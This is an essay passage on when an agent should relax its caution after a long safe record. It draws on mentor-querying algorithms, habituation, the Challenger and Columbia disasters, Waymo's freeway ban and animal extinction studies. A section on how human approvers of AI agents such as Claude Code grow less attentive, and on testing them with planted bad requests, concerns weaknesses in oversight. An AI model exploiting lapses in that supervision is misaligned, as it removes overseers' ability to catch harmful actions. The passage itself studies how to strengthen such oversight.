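A numerical version of their argument shows why. Suppose the agent will meet a million situations, spread evenly along a line of length 1, which is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. Guessing in those sections makes it act wrongly about 450,000 times. Similarity limits the danger of each wrong action, in this example to an average 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. But over 450,000 wrong actions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe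 is only about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy, meaning the rule that links situations to actions, belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and gives less weight to candidates that would have acted differently.
2. In each new situation, it draws a candidate according to these weights and notes the action that the candidate recommends.
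3. It looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it has none on record, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the action without asking.

The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the comparison with earlier answers keeps each one from being very dangerous. Plaut and colleagues prove that the rate of asking approaches zero as the number of encounters grows, and so does the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe.

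*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also has a task to perform. Its actions can change the environment permanently, and nobody resets it after a mistake. The agent's average reward still approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking for help falls to zero.

The fall can be extremely slow. If *n* is the number of features that describe a situation, the number of questions over *T* encounters grows roughly as

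*T*^((2*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 2))

Ignoring constants, the method would require about 32,000 questions over a million encounters with one feature, and about 530,000 with ten. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which no one yet has for complicated environments. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that examples collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

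In this schedule, only the mentor's answers allow the agent to be less cautious. The agent never observes how likely an action was to cause harm, and the algorithm does not take into account that nothing went wrong last time. After a thousand uneventful passes beside a forklift, the warehouse robot would still have to ask about a crane, though one answer about a similar crane might make asking unnecessary. The agent also inherits the mentor's mistakes, since the proof guarantees only that it will do nearly as well as the mentor.

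Asking can still be worth the time if the answers apply widely. Suppose a question takes 50 units of time, and a favourable answer lets the robot pass a whole type of machine at normal speed. The robot will have recovered that time after 50 passes. If every machine is different, the robot would lose less time by passing slowly than by asking.

### The people who are asked habituate too

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is fixed. But a person who has approved the same kind of request hundreds of times without trouble may stop reading the requests, much as computer users click through a security warning they see every morning. The person then approves dangerous requests as readily as harmless ones.

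Suppose 1 in 500 of the robot's requests is dangerous. If the approver catches 90 per cent of these, a dangerous request gets through about once in 5,000 requests. If the approver's attention fades and they catch only 30 per cent, this happens about once in 714 requests, seven times as often. The log barely changes, because almost every request is still approved. A robot that learns from the approver's answers will learn to treat dangerous situations as safe, so the fading attention can affect its behaviour long after it has stopped asking.

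Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, changes with experience. By default, the user has to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions.

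Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Figures from the company's own staff give this some support. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent had become more reliable, staff may have been justified in supervising it less.

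The other reading is that users have habituated. Months without a serious problem may have made checking seem pointless, whether or not the risk had fallen. The rise in interruptions does not rule this out. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so giving up approvals would lead to more interruptions even if people became no more attentive. If sessions are of similar length, giving up approvals could explain the whole rise from 5 to 9 per cent only if people interrupted about 21 per cent of turns when they had given them up and 1 per cent when they had not. That difference would be very large, so experienced users probably do interrupt more readily.

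But users can be ready to interrupt without noticing danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent). People still using the product after 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up, and some may have changed the settings just because they had learned how. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and do not show whether experienced users catch a larger share of harmful actions.

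A designer can measure how reliably reviewers catch bad requests by occasionally inserting one they ought to refuse, with a block that prevents the action even if they approve it. If reviewers catch nine out of ten, their approvals are useful evidence, but if they catch only three, the robot should not relax because of those approvals. Sending fewer routine requests may help, because each one is another harmless repetition. The designer could let the robot handle familiar, reversible actions alone and have it ask only about actions that are new or hard to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers appeared irreversible, which would leave few enough for a person to read each one properly.

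## Hazards that have not struck yet

In *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. The chicken's record of past safety is accurate, yet on the last morning it expects food.

Russell separates two questions that the example tends to blur: why repetition makes animals and people expect more of the same, and whether they have good grounds to do so. He thinks the grounds are real but limited. The more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more likely they are to occur together next time. But a probability is always relative to certain data, and further data can change it. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should become less sure on learning how much colour varies within other species.

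By that standard the chicken reasons well from what it knows. If the farmer kills his chickens on their 43rd day, then after 42 safe days the counting rule puts the chance of harm the next day at 1/44, or 2.3 per cent, although harm is certain. The mistake is to assume that tomorrow comes from the same unchanging process as the days before it. The farmer is fattening the chicken for slaughter, so the danger depends on its age and is greatest when the safe record is longest.

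Other chickens' records would have helped only if they included ages, which would have shown that every chicken died on its 43rd day. Without ages, a thousand such records give an average of one death per 43 days of life, which is again 2.3 per cent a day.

### Four hazards behind the same record

If a robot has passed a machine 10,000 times without harm, the machine may be harmless, or it may pose one of four kinds of hazard, each of which could have produced the same log.

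| Hazard | Why it has not struck | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Harm is unlikely on any one pass, and the robot has been lucky | More passes, other robots' records, near misses |
| Starts later | The machine was safe, but something in it is wearing out | Inspections, records from older machines |
| Held back by caution | A slow robot avoids the harm or never triggers it | A log of what the precaution prevented, trials without it |
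| A waiting adversary | Someone is holding off until the robot relaxes | Knowledge of who could gain, checks at unpredictable times |

More passes help only when a hazard has not struck because it is rare. If the machine has a bearing that breaks after 12,000 cycles, each safe pass brings the break closer, as each meal brought the chicken closer to slaughter. A technician who measures the wear can predict the break, and so can anyone with records from a similar machine that has already run for 15,000 cycles.

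If the robot's caution is preventing harm, a log of harms will not show the hazard. Suppose the robot has braked for the machine's arm three times in 10,000 slow passes, and could not have stopped in time at normal speed. The log shows no harm, but the probability of harm at normal speed is about 3 in 10,000, three times the robot's threshold. If the arm reacts only to fast movement, the robot will have no reason to brake on slow passes, so the designer has to test for the hazard by sending something fast and expendable past the machine.

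An adversary differs from the other three because it responds to the schedule for relaxing caution. Shen and Dayan made this point about predators that wait for their prey to relax. It also applies to a thief who knows that a delivery robot stops checking its cargo after 10,000 safe trips. The thief holds off while the checks continue, so an uneventful trip during that time is no evidence about whether thieves are a threat.

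The robot can respond by continuing to check some trips at random. If it checks one trip in ten and the thief can't tell which, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failure. The thief then loses on average if the penalty for getting caught is more than nine times the gain from a successful theft. Checking this way takes a tenth of the effort of full caution. It also gives the robot some evidence, since a thief may strike on a trip that looks unguarded but is being checked.

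### A thousand agents and one rare hazard

Suppose 1,000 robots in separate warehouses each pass the same type of machine 500 times, with a 0.001 probability of harm on each pass. The chance that a particular robot sees no harm is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent.

| Harms a robot sees | Number of robots (rounded) | Harm rate in its own log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 0 |
| One | 303 | 0.002 |
| Two or more | 90 | 0.004 or more |

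No robot's log shows the true rate. If each robot treats the rate in its log as the true one, 606 will classify the machine as safe. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, those robots will speed up to save 1 unit of time and lose an average of 10 units per pass to accidents.

The methods described earlier do not support that conclusion. After 500 safe passes, the counting rule estimates the harm probability at 1 in 502, about twice the true figure, and the rule of three shows only that it is probably below 0.006. A robot that initially considered this hazard and no hazard equally likely should now be 62 per cent confident that there is no hazard. The mistake is to infer "no hazard" from "no harm in 500 passes". Russell notes that a general law is always less probable than its next instance. The gap is wide here, because the next pass is 99.9 per cent likely to be safe even though the machine is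 ten times too dangerous.

Pooling the records corrects the part of the error that is due to luck. The fleet's 500,000 passes will contain about 500 harms (usually between 456 and 544), so the pooled estimate will be close to 0.001. If the robots share their logs as they go, they learn much sooner, because the chance that the whole fleet sees no harm in its first 5,000 passes (five per robot) is less than 1 per cent. The robots could then slow down again before most of the harms happened.

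Pooling can also hide a hazard that is concentrated in a few places. If the machine is harmless on dry floors but causes harm on one pass in ten on wet ones, and ten of the 1,000 warehouses always have wet floors, the expected number of harms across the fleet is again 500 and the pooled estimate is again 0.001. That estimate is too high for 990 warehouses and a hundred times too low for the other ten. A designer can detect this by counting the robots with clean logs. There would be about 606 if the danger were the same everywhere, but here there are at least 990.

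Missing logs distort the estimate more than mixed ones do. If every accident destroys the robot's memory, the pool contains only the 606 clean logs, which together record 303,000 safe passes. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the harm probability of about 1 in 101,000, roughly a hundredth of the true value. Pooling also cannot reveal a hazard that starts on the 501st pass, or one that every robot in the fleet prevents by taking the same precaution.

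### Rare harms in decisions from experience

People who learn about risks from their own experience make a similar mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles for small sums of money. Half of the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

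One of the six choices is close to the robot's. The students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the probabilities, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had sampled. All 12 samplers who had seen the big loss less than 10 per cent of the time gambled, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least 10 per cent of the time.

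The samplers typically stopped after about 15 draws, divided between the two buttons. Across all six choices, 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. The small samples partly explain this. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times and the rare outcome has a probability of 0.1, about 392 will see it less often than the expected two times, and about 323 will see it more often.

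The students also relied more on what they had seen recently. The average payoff in the second half of their draws predicted 75 per cent of their choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. A rare loss is seldom among the latest outcomes, so people who favour recent evidence can neglect it even after a long search. A robot that forgot old encounters to keep up with changes would have the same problem. If it remembers only its last 500 passes and the probability of harm is 0.001 per pass, its memory will contain no harm about 61 per cent of the time, however long it has been working.

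Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is due to sampling alone. In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices, Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between described and experienced risks, and that the difference varied with the type of choice. It shrank but did not disappear when people saw representative samples. *Adaptive exploration*, an interactive page by Wulff, Markant and colleagues (2019), lets readers try to reproduce the data with 10,000 simulated people. For choices between a safe and a risky option, the simulated people match the data best when they draw about ten times from each option and then weigh what they have seen without distortion. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain.

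A designer can prevent a robot from misweighing the evidence it has, but if Wulff and colleagues are right, most of the problem would remain. Even a robot that calculates perfectly cannot account for a harm it has never met unless someone tells it about that harm. The students who read the probabilities had the advantage of being told, which animals lack. Hertwig and colleagues cite an experiment in which bumblebees underestimated rare outcomes while foraging, much as the human samplers seem to have done.

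### Near misses

A near miss is an encounter in which only luck prevented harm. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, which makes them valuable evidence when the hazard is rare. Suppose the machine's arm swings close to a passing robot on 1 pass in 100, and hits it on one in ten of those passes. The probability of harm per pass is again 0.001. After 500 passes each, about 606 of the 1,000 robots have recorded no harm, but only about 7 have recorded neither harm nor a near miss. A robot with five near misses in 500 passes can estimate the danger quite well before its first accident, if someone knows how often a near miss becomes a hit.

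People often judge a near miss much as they would a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and people from the space industry to judge a manager who had skipped an investigation of a possible spacecraft fault. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story. In the first, the mission succeeded; in the second, the fault appeared, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position; in the third, the sun was in a different position and the spacecraft was lost. People judged the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the success, and much more harshly after the loss.

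Dillon and Tinsley also had people steer a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive on through dangerous weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses drove on more often than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley argue that near misses make the same probability of failure feel less dangerous.

Some near misses do justify more confidence. If a light beam triggers a stop when a person's arm is 10 centimetres from the robot, as its designers intended, the safeguard has passed a test. No safeguard has worked if the robot misses the arm only because it happened to be late. Recording both cases as "no harm" hides this difference, so each log entry should also include what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again.

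### The space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. After several earlier flights, all of which had returned safely, engineers had found heat damage to the rubber rings that sealed these joints.

In his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman described how officials came to find damage to the shuttle's O-rings reassuring. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of its radius deep. A test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong with the joint or with their understanding of it.

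The record also mixed launches at different temperatures. All four earlier launches below 65°F (18°C) had produced damaged rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer launches. *Challenger* took off at about 36°F (2°C), and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). The twenty-four successful missions were therefore very weak evidence that a launch in such cold would be safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. After each flight with damaged rings, engineers and managers widened their idea of acceptable damage, mostly in good faith and through official reviews. The next result then looked close to normal, even if it was far from what the design allowed. In terms of a schedule for relaxing caution, they moved the threshold to fit the record when they should have kept it fixed.

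Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan's account overemphasizes culture at the expense of power. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather, and their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Both explanations can be partly true, but they call for different remedies. Limits written down before the first flight would counter a gradual shift in standards, but they would not help much if the people who notice a breach have no authority to stop the launch.

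In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Investigators found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions that had usable images. The design did not permit foam loss, but managers had come to regard it mainly as a maintenance problem. Even if foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still have been about a one in three chance that the first 112 flights would all survive.

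Normalised deviance is easier to recognise after an accident than before one. Engineers accept many small departures from a design that never cause harm, and investigators rarely study those. The shuttle cases show that a record of survived anomalies can mislead experts, but not how often it does.

### Animals that are used to people

Wild animals that live near tourists have a long history of safe contact with people. In *How Nature-Based Tourism Might Increase Prey Vulnerability to Predators* (2015), Geffroy, Samia and colleagues argue that this could put the animals in danger. Animals that stop fleeing from people may also become slower to flee from predators. If predators avoid places with people, prey there can relax without learning anything about predators, and may be unprepared when the people leave.

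There is good evidence that the presence of people can protect prey from predators. As brown bears returned to the Yellowstone area, Joel Berger (2007) found that pregnant moose moved closer to roads to give birth, apparently because the bears avoided traffic. An uneventful season beside the road is evidence that the roadside is safe, not that bears are harmless. The same problem arises when caution prevents harm, except that here the protection comes from someone else.

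Whether tameness towards people carries over to predators is less certain. Habituation is partly specific to its stimulus, so an animal that can tell a hiker from a wolf may stay wary of wolves. In a later analysis of 173 species, Geffroy and colleagues (2020) found that contact with people weakened defences against predators, and that domestication weakened them about three times as fast as urban life did. But they did not measure how many animals predators killed. Tourism can also pay for guards who keep poachers away, so its overall effect on survival may be positive.

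The danger is clearer when the new threat is also human. Kasereka and colleagues (2006) reported that gorillas used to visitors in Kahuzi-Biega National Park, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, were especially vulnerable to poachers. The gorillas had correctly learned that their usual visitors were harmless, and until poachers shoot, they look much like those visitors.

### Waymo's robotaxis on freeways

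By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271 million driverless miles. Waymo reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers.

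On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says the construction closure incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, while its cars kept operating on city streets.

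The injury record is consistent with the restriction. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Even a perfect record on city streets would be weak evidence about a closed freeway lane, just as the shuttle's warm launches were weak evidence about a cold launch. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

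Cars had entered closures before, so in that sense this hazard had already struck. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, lists one case in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Seven more cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026), which cites the same filing. The filing says this happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

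Waymo paused its freeway service and began updating the software on 16 June. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The next closure incident that California's officials cited came 133 days later. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department saying the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions".

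How well those 133 days tested the update depends on how many closures the cars met, which can't be determined from the number of days or miles alone. If the cars meet a confusing closure once in 100,000 freeway miles, they will meet only about ten in a million miles. Even if they handle all ten correctly, that gives 95 per cent confidence only that they fail at fewer than about 26 per cent of such closures.

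The incidents also came in clusters, with the 16 cars entering closures on only four dates. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a large fleet does not provide as many independent tests as it has cars. Pooling their records helps to find a shared weakness once one car has exposed it, but not if no car has yet met a closure that would expose it.

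Waymo's cars have also had trouble with unusual conditions other than construction zones. In May, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over their handling of closed freeway lanes and their failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These problems don't show that the cars are worse than people on freeways, because human drivers also enter construction zones and floods, and nobody has published a comparison for those conditions.

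The department treated the 5 November entry into the closure as evidence of danger because workers and equipment were present, even though a count of injuries would have shown nothing that day. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department wants proof before it reopens the freeways that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Staged closures could supply that proof faster than ordinary driving. By the rule of three, 300 different staged closures without a mistake would support 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, if they resemble real closures closely enough. Waymo is also still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the cars can encounter real closures while someone is there to limit the damage.

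## Making caution return when the danger changes

A robot that has relaxed beside a dangerous machine will eventually have an accident, and how much harm follows depends on how soon the robot becomes cautious again. In animals, repeated harmless exposure to a stimulus weakens both the response to it and the readiness to learn that it has become dangerous. A designer should copy only the first effect, so that the robot stops slowing down for a machine that has given no trouble but stays ready to learn when trouble starts.

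### Surprise restores learning

*Bayesian theories of conditioning in a changing world* (Courville, Daw and Touretzky, 2006) reviews experiments in which a surprising event restored animals' readiness to learn after preexposure had slowed it. Hall and Pearce found that pairing a stimulus with a weak shock made animals slower to learn later that it signalled a stronger one. Preexposure to the stimulus without any shock also slowed this learning. But animals that received the stimulus first with weak shocks and then with none learned about the strong shock quickly, apparently because the change surprised them.

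Harmless events can have a similar effect. Blaisdell and colleagues preexposed one stimulus, then added a second, unfamiliar one when they began the pairings. Preexposure and an added stimulus each normally slow learning about the first stimulus, but together they slowed it less than either did alone.

In the Pearce–Hall equations, a surprising outcome raises associability directly. Courville and his co-authors suggest that it should, because a surprise is evidence that the world has changed, and if it has, earlier encounters are a poorer guide to the present. The animal is therefore less certain of what it knows and gives more weight to what happens next. This reasoning also explains Blaisdell's result, which the Pearce–Hall equations can't account for because they measure surprise only by outcomes such as shocks. Blaisdell and colleagues explained the result differently, proposing that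 stimuli compete when the animal responds and not while it learns.

Animals go on responding for longer after an outcome stops if it used to follow the stimulus on a random half of trials than if it followed every time. Courville and colleagues point out that these animals are used to missing outcomes, so it takes more missing outcomes for them to detect a change. The Pearce–Hall equations instead imply that the animals will adjust quickly, because they can never predict the outcome exactly and associability therefore stays high. The evidence is mixed, however, since one experiment found that animals kept turning towards a stimulus with random outcomes, a sign of continued attention.

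Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, expresses the difference between change and noise in an equation. An agent tracks a quantity that drifts, using readings that contain random error. The share of each surprise that should go into its estimate is

*K* = (*P* + *v*) / (*P* + *v* + *s*)

*P* is the uncertainty left over from earlier readings, *v* is the variance of the drift since the last reading, and *s* is the variance of the random error. If *P* + *v* and *s* are both 1, the agent should move its estimate halfway to the new reading. If *s* is 9 instead, it should move only a tenth of the way. Drift and error both make readings vary, so the agent has to tell them apart by their pattern over time. In Piray's simulations, an agent that could not recognise random error mistook it for change and explored the noisiest options 2.6 times as often as an agent that could.

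The pattern of accidents can be just as informative. Suppose a machine has caused ten minor collisions in 1,000 passes. If they are scattered evenly, the risk of a collision on each pass is probably steady at about 1 in 100. If all ten happened in the last 100 passes, that record is more than 100 million times as likely under a risk that changed after the 900th pass as under one that stayed the same.

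### Three assumptions about change

How quickly a robot becomes cautious again depends on the assumptions about change that its designer builds into it. The table compares three designs after 10,000 safe encounters.

| Design | Harms in a row that raise the estimate to one half | Lowest estimate that a safe record can produce |
|---|---|---|
| The harm probability never changes | 10,000 | No lower limit |
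| Each encounter reduces the weight of older evidence by 1% | 69 | About 1 in 100 |
| The harm probability may change, with a chance of 0.001 per encounter | 1 | About 1 in 2,000 |

The first design is the counting rule, whose estimate reaches one half only when the harms are as numerous as the safe encounters.

In the second design, the latest encounter counts in full, the one before it counts as 0.99 of an encounter, the one before that as 0.99², and so on. These weights never add up to more than 100, however long the safe record is. After *k* harms in a row, the safe encounters count for 100 × 0.99^*k* and the harms make up the rest of the 100. The two totals are equal when 0.99^*k* is one half, which takes 69 harms.

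In the third design, a change sets the harm probability to a new value, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose the robot considers only a change at the present encounter. When the first harm occurs, there are two explanations:

- The danger has just changed, and the new danger caused the harm. The chance of this was 0.001 × 1/2, or 0.0005.
- Nothing has changed, and the harm was bad luck. The chance of this was 0.999 × 1/10,002, or about 0.0001.

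The danger is five times as likely to have changed as not, so the robot should be 83 per cent confident that it has changed. If it has, the counting rule starts over and gives 2/3 after one harm. The overall estimate is therefore 0.83 × 2/3, or about 0.56.

This robot becomes cautious at once, but it can never relax fully. Before every encounter there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the danger has just changed, and the average chance of harm after a change is one half. The robot's estimated chance of harm therefore never falls below about 1 in 2,000, but it may pass at normal speed only when the estimate is below 1 in 10,000. If we also count changes at earlier encounters that have not yet caused harm, the minimum doubles to about 1 in 1,000, and a single harm raises the estimate to 0.45 instead of 0.56.

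Discounting old evidence sets an even higher floor on the estimated risk, about 1 in 100. A designer could lower the floor to about 1 in 10,000 by discounting only 0.01 per cent per encounter, but it would then take about 6,900 harms in a row to bring the estimate back to one half.

### Lowering the floor

The floor in the third design comes from an assumed rate of change, and the safe record is evidence about that rate. If the danger changed on average once in 1,000 encounters, the chance of no change in 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000. Some changes might have gone unnoticed because they left the danger very low, but most would have caused harm by now. The model that Courville and colleagues propose for animals also estimates the speed of change. A robot that did the same would lower its floor as its safe record grew.

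Allowing for even a small chance of change is enough to bring caution back after an accident. Suppose a robot has made 30,000 safe passes and assumes that the danger changes only once in a million passes. Counting earlier changes too, the floor on its estimate of the danger is about 1 in a million, so it can pass at normal speed. After an accident, a robot using the counting rule would keep passing at normal speed, but this robot's estimate jumps to about 1.5 per cent and it slows down. After 29 slow passes with no further sign of danger, the estimate drops below 1 in 10,000 again and the robot speeds up.

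The designer can also have the robot monitor the machine for signs of change, such as a different outline, a new noise or an entry in the maintenance log. If changes happen once in 1,000 passes and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them before the next pass, unnoticed changes happen only once in 20,000 passes, and the floor falls to about the same rate. But the monitor will raise an alarm about every 1,000 passes. Unless someone can inspect the machine after each alarm and confirm that it is as safe as before, the robot will have to start a new record each time, before it has finished the last one.

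Knowing when changes happen also helps. If technicians only alter the machine overnight, the robot can make its slow passes in the morning and speed up later in the day. If the floor can't be lowered, the designer may be able to raise the threshold instead. A padded bumper that cut the loss from a collision from 10,000 units to 500 would let the robot pass at normal speed when the chance of a collision is below 1 in 500.

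### How fear returns after extinction

Animals that have learned to fear a stimulus and then lost the fear are quick to become afraid again. The original learning survives extinction, so fear can return after a delay, after a reminder such as an unexpected shock, or in a different place.

A therapist would call this a relapse, but a robot's designer may want something similar. After a technician repairs a dangerous machine, the robot should keep its record of the dangerous period. If the same fault comes back, the robot could then return to its old level of caution without relearning it through more accidents.

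In the model that groups encounters by their hidden cause, the old fear survives because the animal infers a new, safe cause when the shocks stop abruptly. It assigns the harmless encounters to that cause, and its knowledge of the dangerous one stays the same. If so, reducing the shocks gradually should keep all the encounters in one group, so that the harmless ones revise the original fear.

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this in rats. Each rat first received three tones that ended with a foot shock. The next day it heard 24 more tones under one of three conditions:

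| Condition | Tones that ended with a shock |
|---|---|
| Standard extinction | None |
| Gradual extinction | 1st, 3rd, 6th, 10th and 15th |
| Reversed order | 1st, 6th, 10th, 13th and 15th |

The second and third conditions contained the same number of shocks, and in both the shocks stopped after the 15th tone. Before that, they became rarer in the gradual condition and more frequent in the reversed condition. Thirty days later, fear had returned in the rats from the standard and reversed conditions, but hardly at all in those from the gradual condition. Reminder shocks produced the same pattern.

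In a *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) reported that one day after extinction, fear had risen in both groups of rats that received extra shocks but not in the group given standard extinction. A test on that day alone would have suggested that standard extinction worked best.

The original model could not explain why the order of the shocks mattered. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) added several assumptions that let the model rank the three conditions correctly. In the revised model, a cause that was active recently is more likely to be active now. One day after standard extinction, the safe cause is much more recent than the dangerous one, so the animal expects no shock. After 30 days, the two causes are almost equally recent, so fear returns. Recent encounters also count for more when the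 animal estimates how dangerous a cause is, and between sessions the animal settles on a single interpretation of what happened. The revised model still predicted too large a fall in fear after gradual extinction, and Song and colleagues adjusted its settings to match the results it was meant to explain.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, gave rats weaker shocks instead of making the shocks rarer. Over successive days they halved the current from 0.8 milliamps to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, then stopped the shocks. Fear returned less in these rats than in rats whose shocks stopped abruptly. Giving the weaker shocks in a jumbled order did not stop fear returning after a reminder, and going straight to the weakest shock did not stop it returning with time. The groups had only about eight rats each, and not every test showed a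 difference.

The evidence in people is more limited. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, compared the two methods in 31 people. According to Song and colleagues, gradual extinction reduced the return of fear when measured by startle, but not when measured by sweating or people's own ratings. *The effect of gradual extinction training* was inconclusive because people in the gradual group still expected the unpleasant outcome when extinction ended.

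### Danger that grows slowly

None of these experiments tested a danger that grows gradually from nothing. If the account is right, the same sorting should make such a danger hard to notice. Each encounter would be so similar to the last that the animal would group them together and never infer that something had changed. It would still revise its estimate of the danger, but without the surprise that speeds up learning.

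A robot that learns only from accidents would react too late to gradual wear, however it processed those accidents. Suppose a machine starts out harmless, and wear adds 1 in a million to the probability of harm at each pass. After 100 passes, the machine is too dangerous to pass at normal speed. But half of all robots would still have had no accident after about 1,180 passes, when the probability of harm is 12 times the limit for normal speed.

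The designer therefore needs to measure something that changes before anyone gets hurt, and compare it with a fixed starting point. Suppose the machine's arm initially clears the robot by 60 centimetres and wear reduces the gap by 1 centimetre a week. An alarm that goes off when the gap differs from last week's by more than 5 centimetres won't go off before the arm hits the robot. If the alarm compares the gap with the original 60 centimetres instead, it goes off in the sixth week.

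Several small signs can also together show that the danger has changed. Kennedy and colleagues found that gradual extinction lost its advantage over the standard method, and even did worse, if it took place somewhere new or began three weeks after the original shocks. They infer that a slightly weaker shock and a new place are together surprising enough to start a new memory, although the weaker shock alone is not. A monitor could likewise combine a slightly smaller gap, a slightly hotter motor and a new noise, none of which would justify an alarm by itself.

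### Why people miss rare targets

Many safety systems rely on a person to notice when the danger changes, but people often miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

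People miss still rarer targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

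Searchers seem to keep their ability to recognise a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they would report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items showed no consistent change. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there had been nothing to find. Small studies reported the most extreme shifts, so the average may be too high. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to drifting attention.

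### Planting hazards

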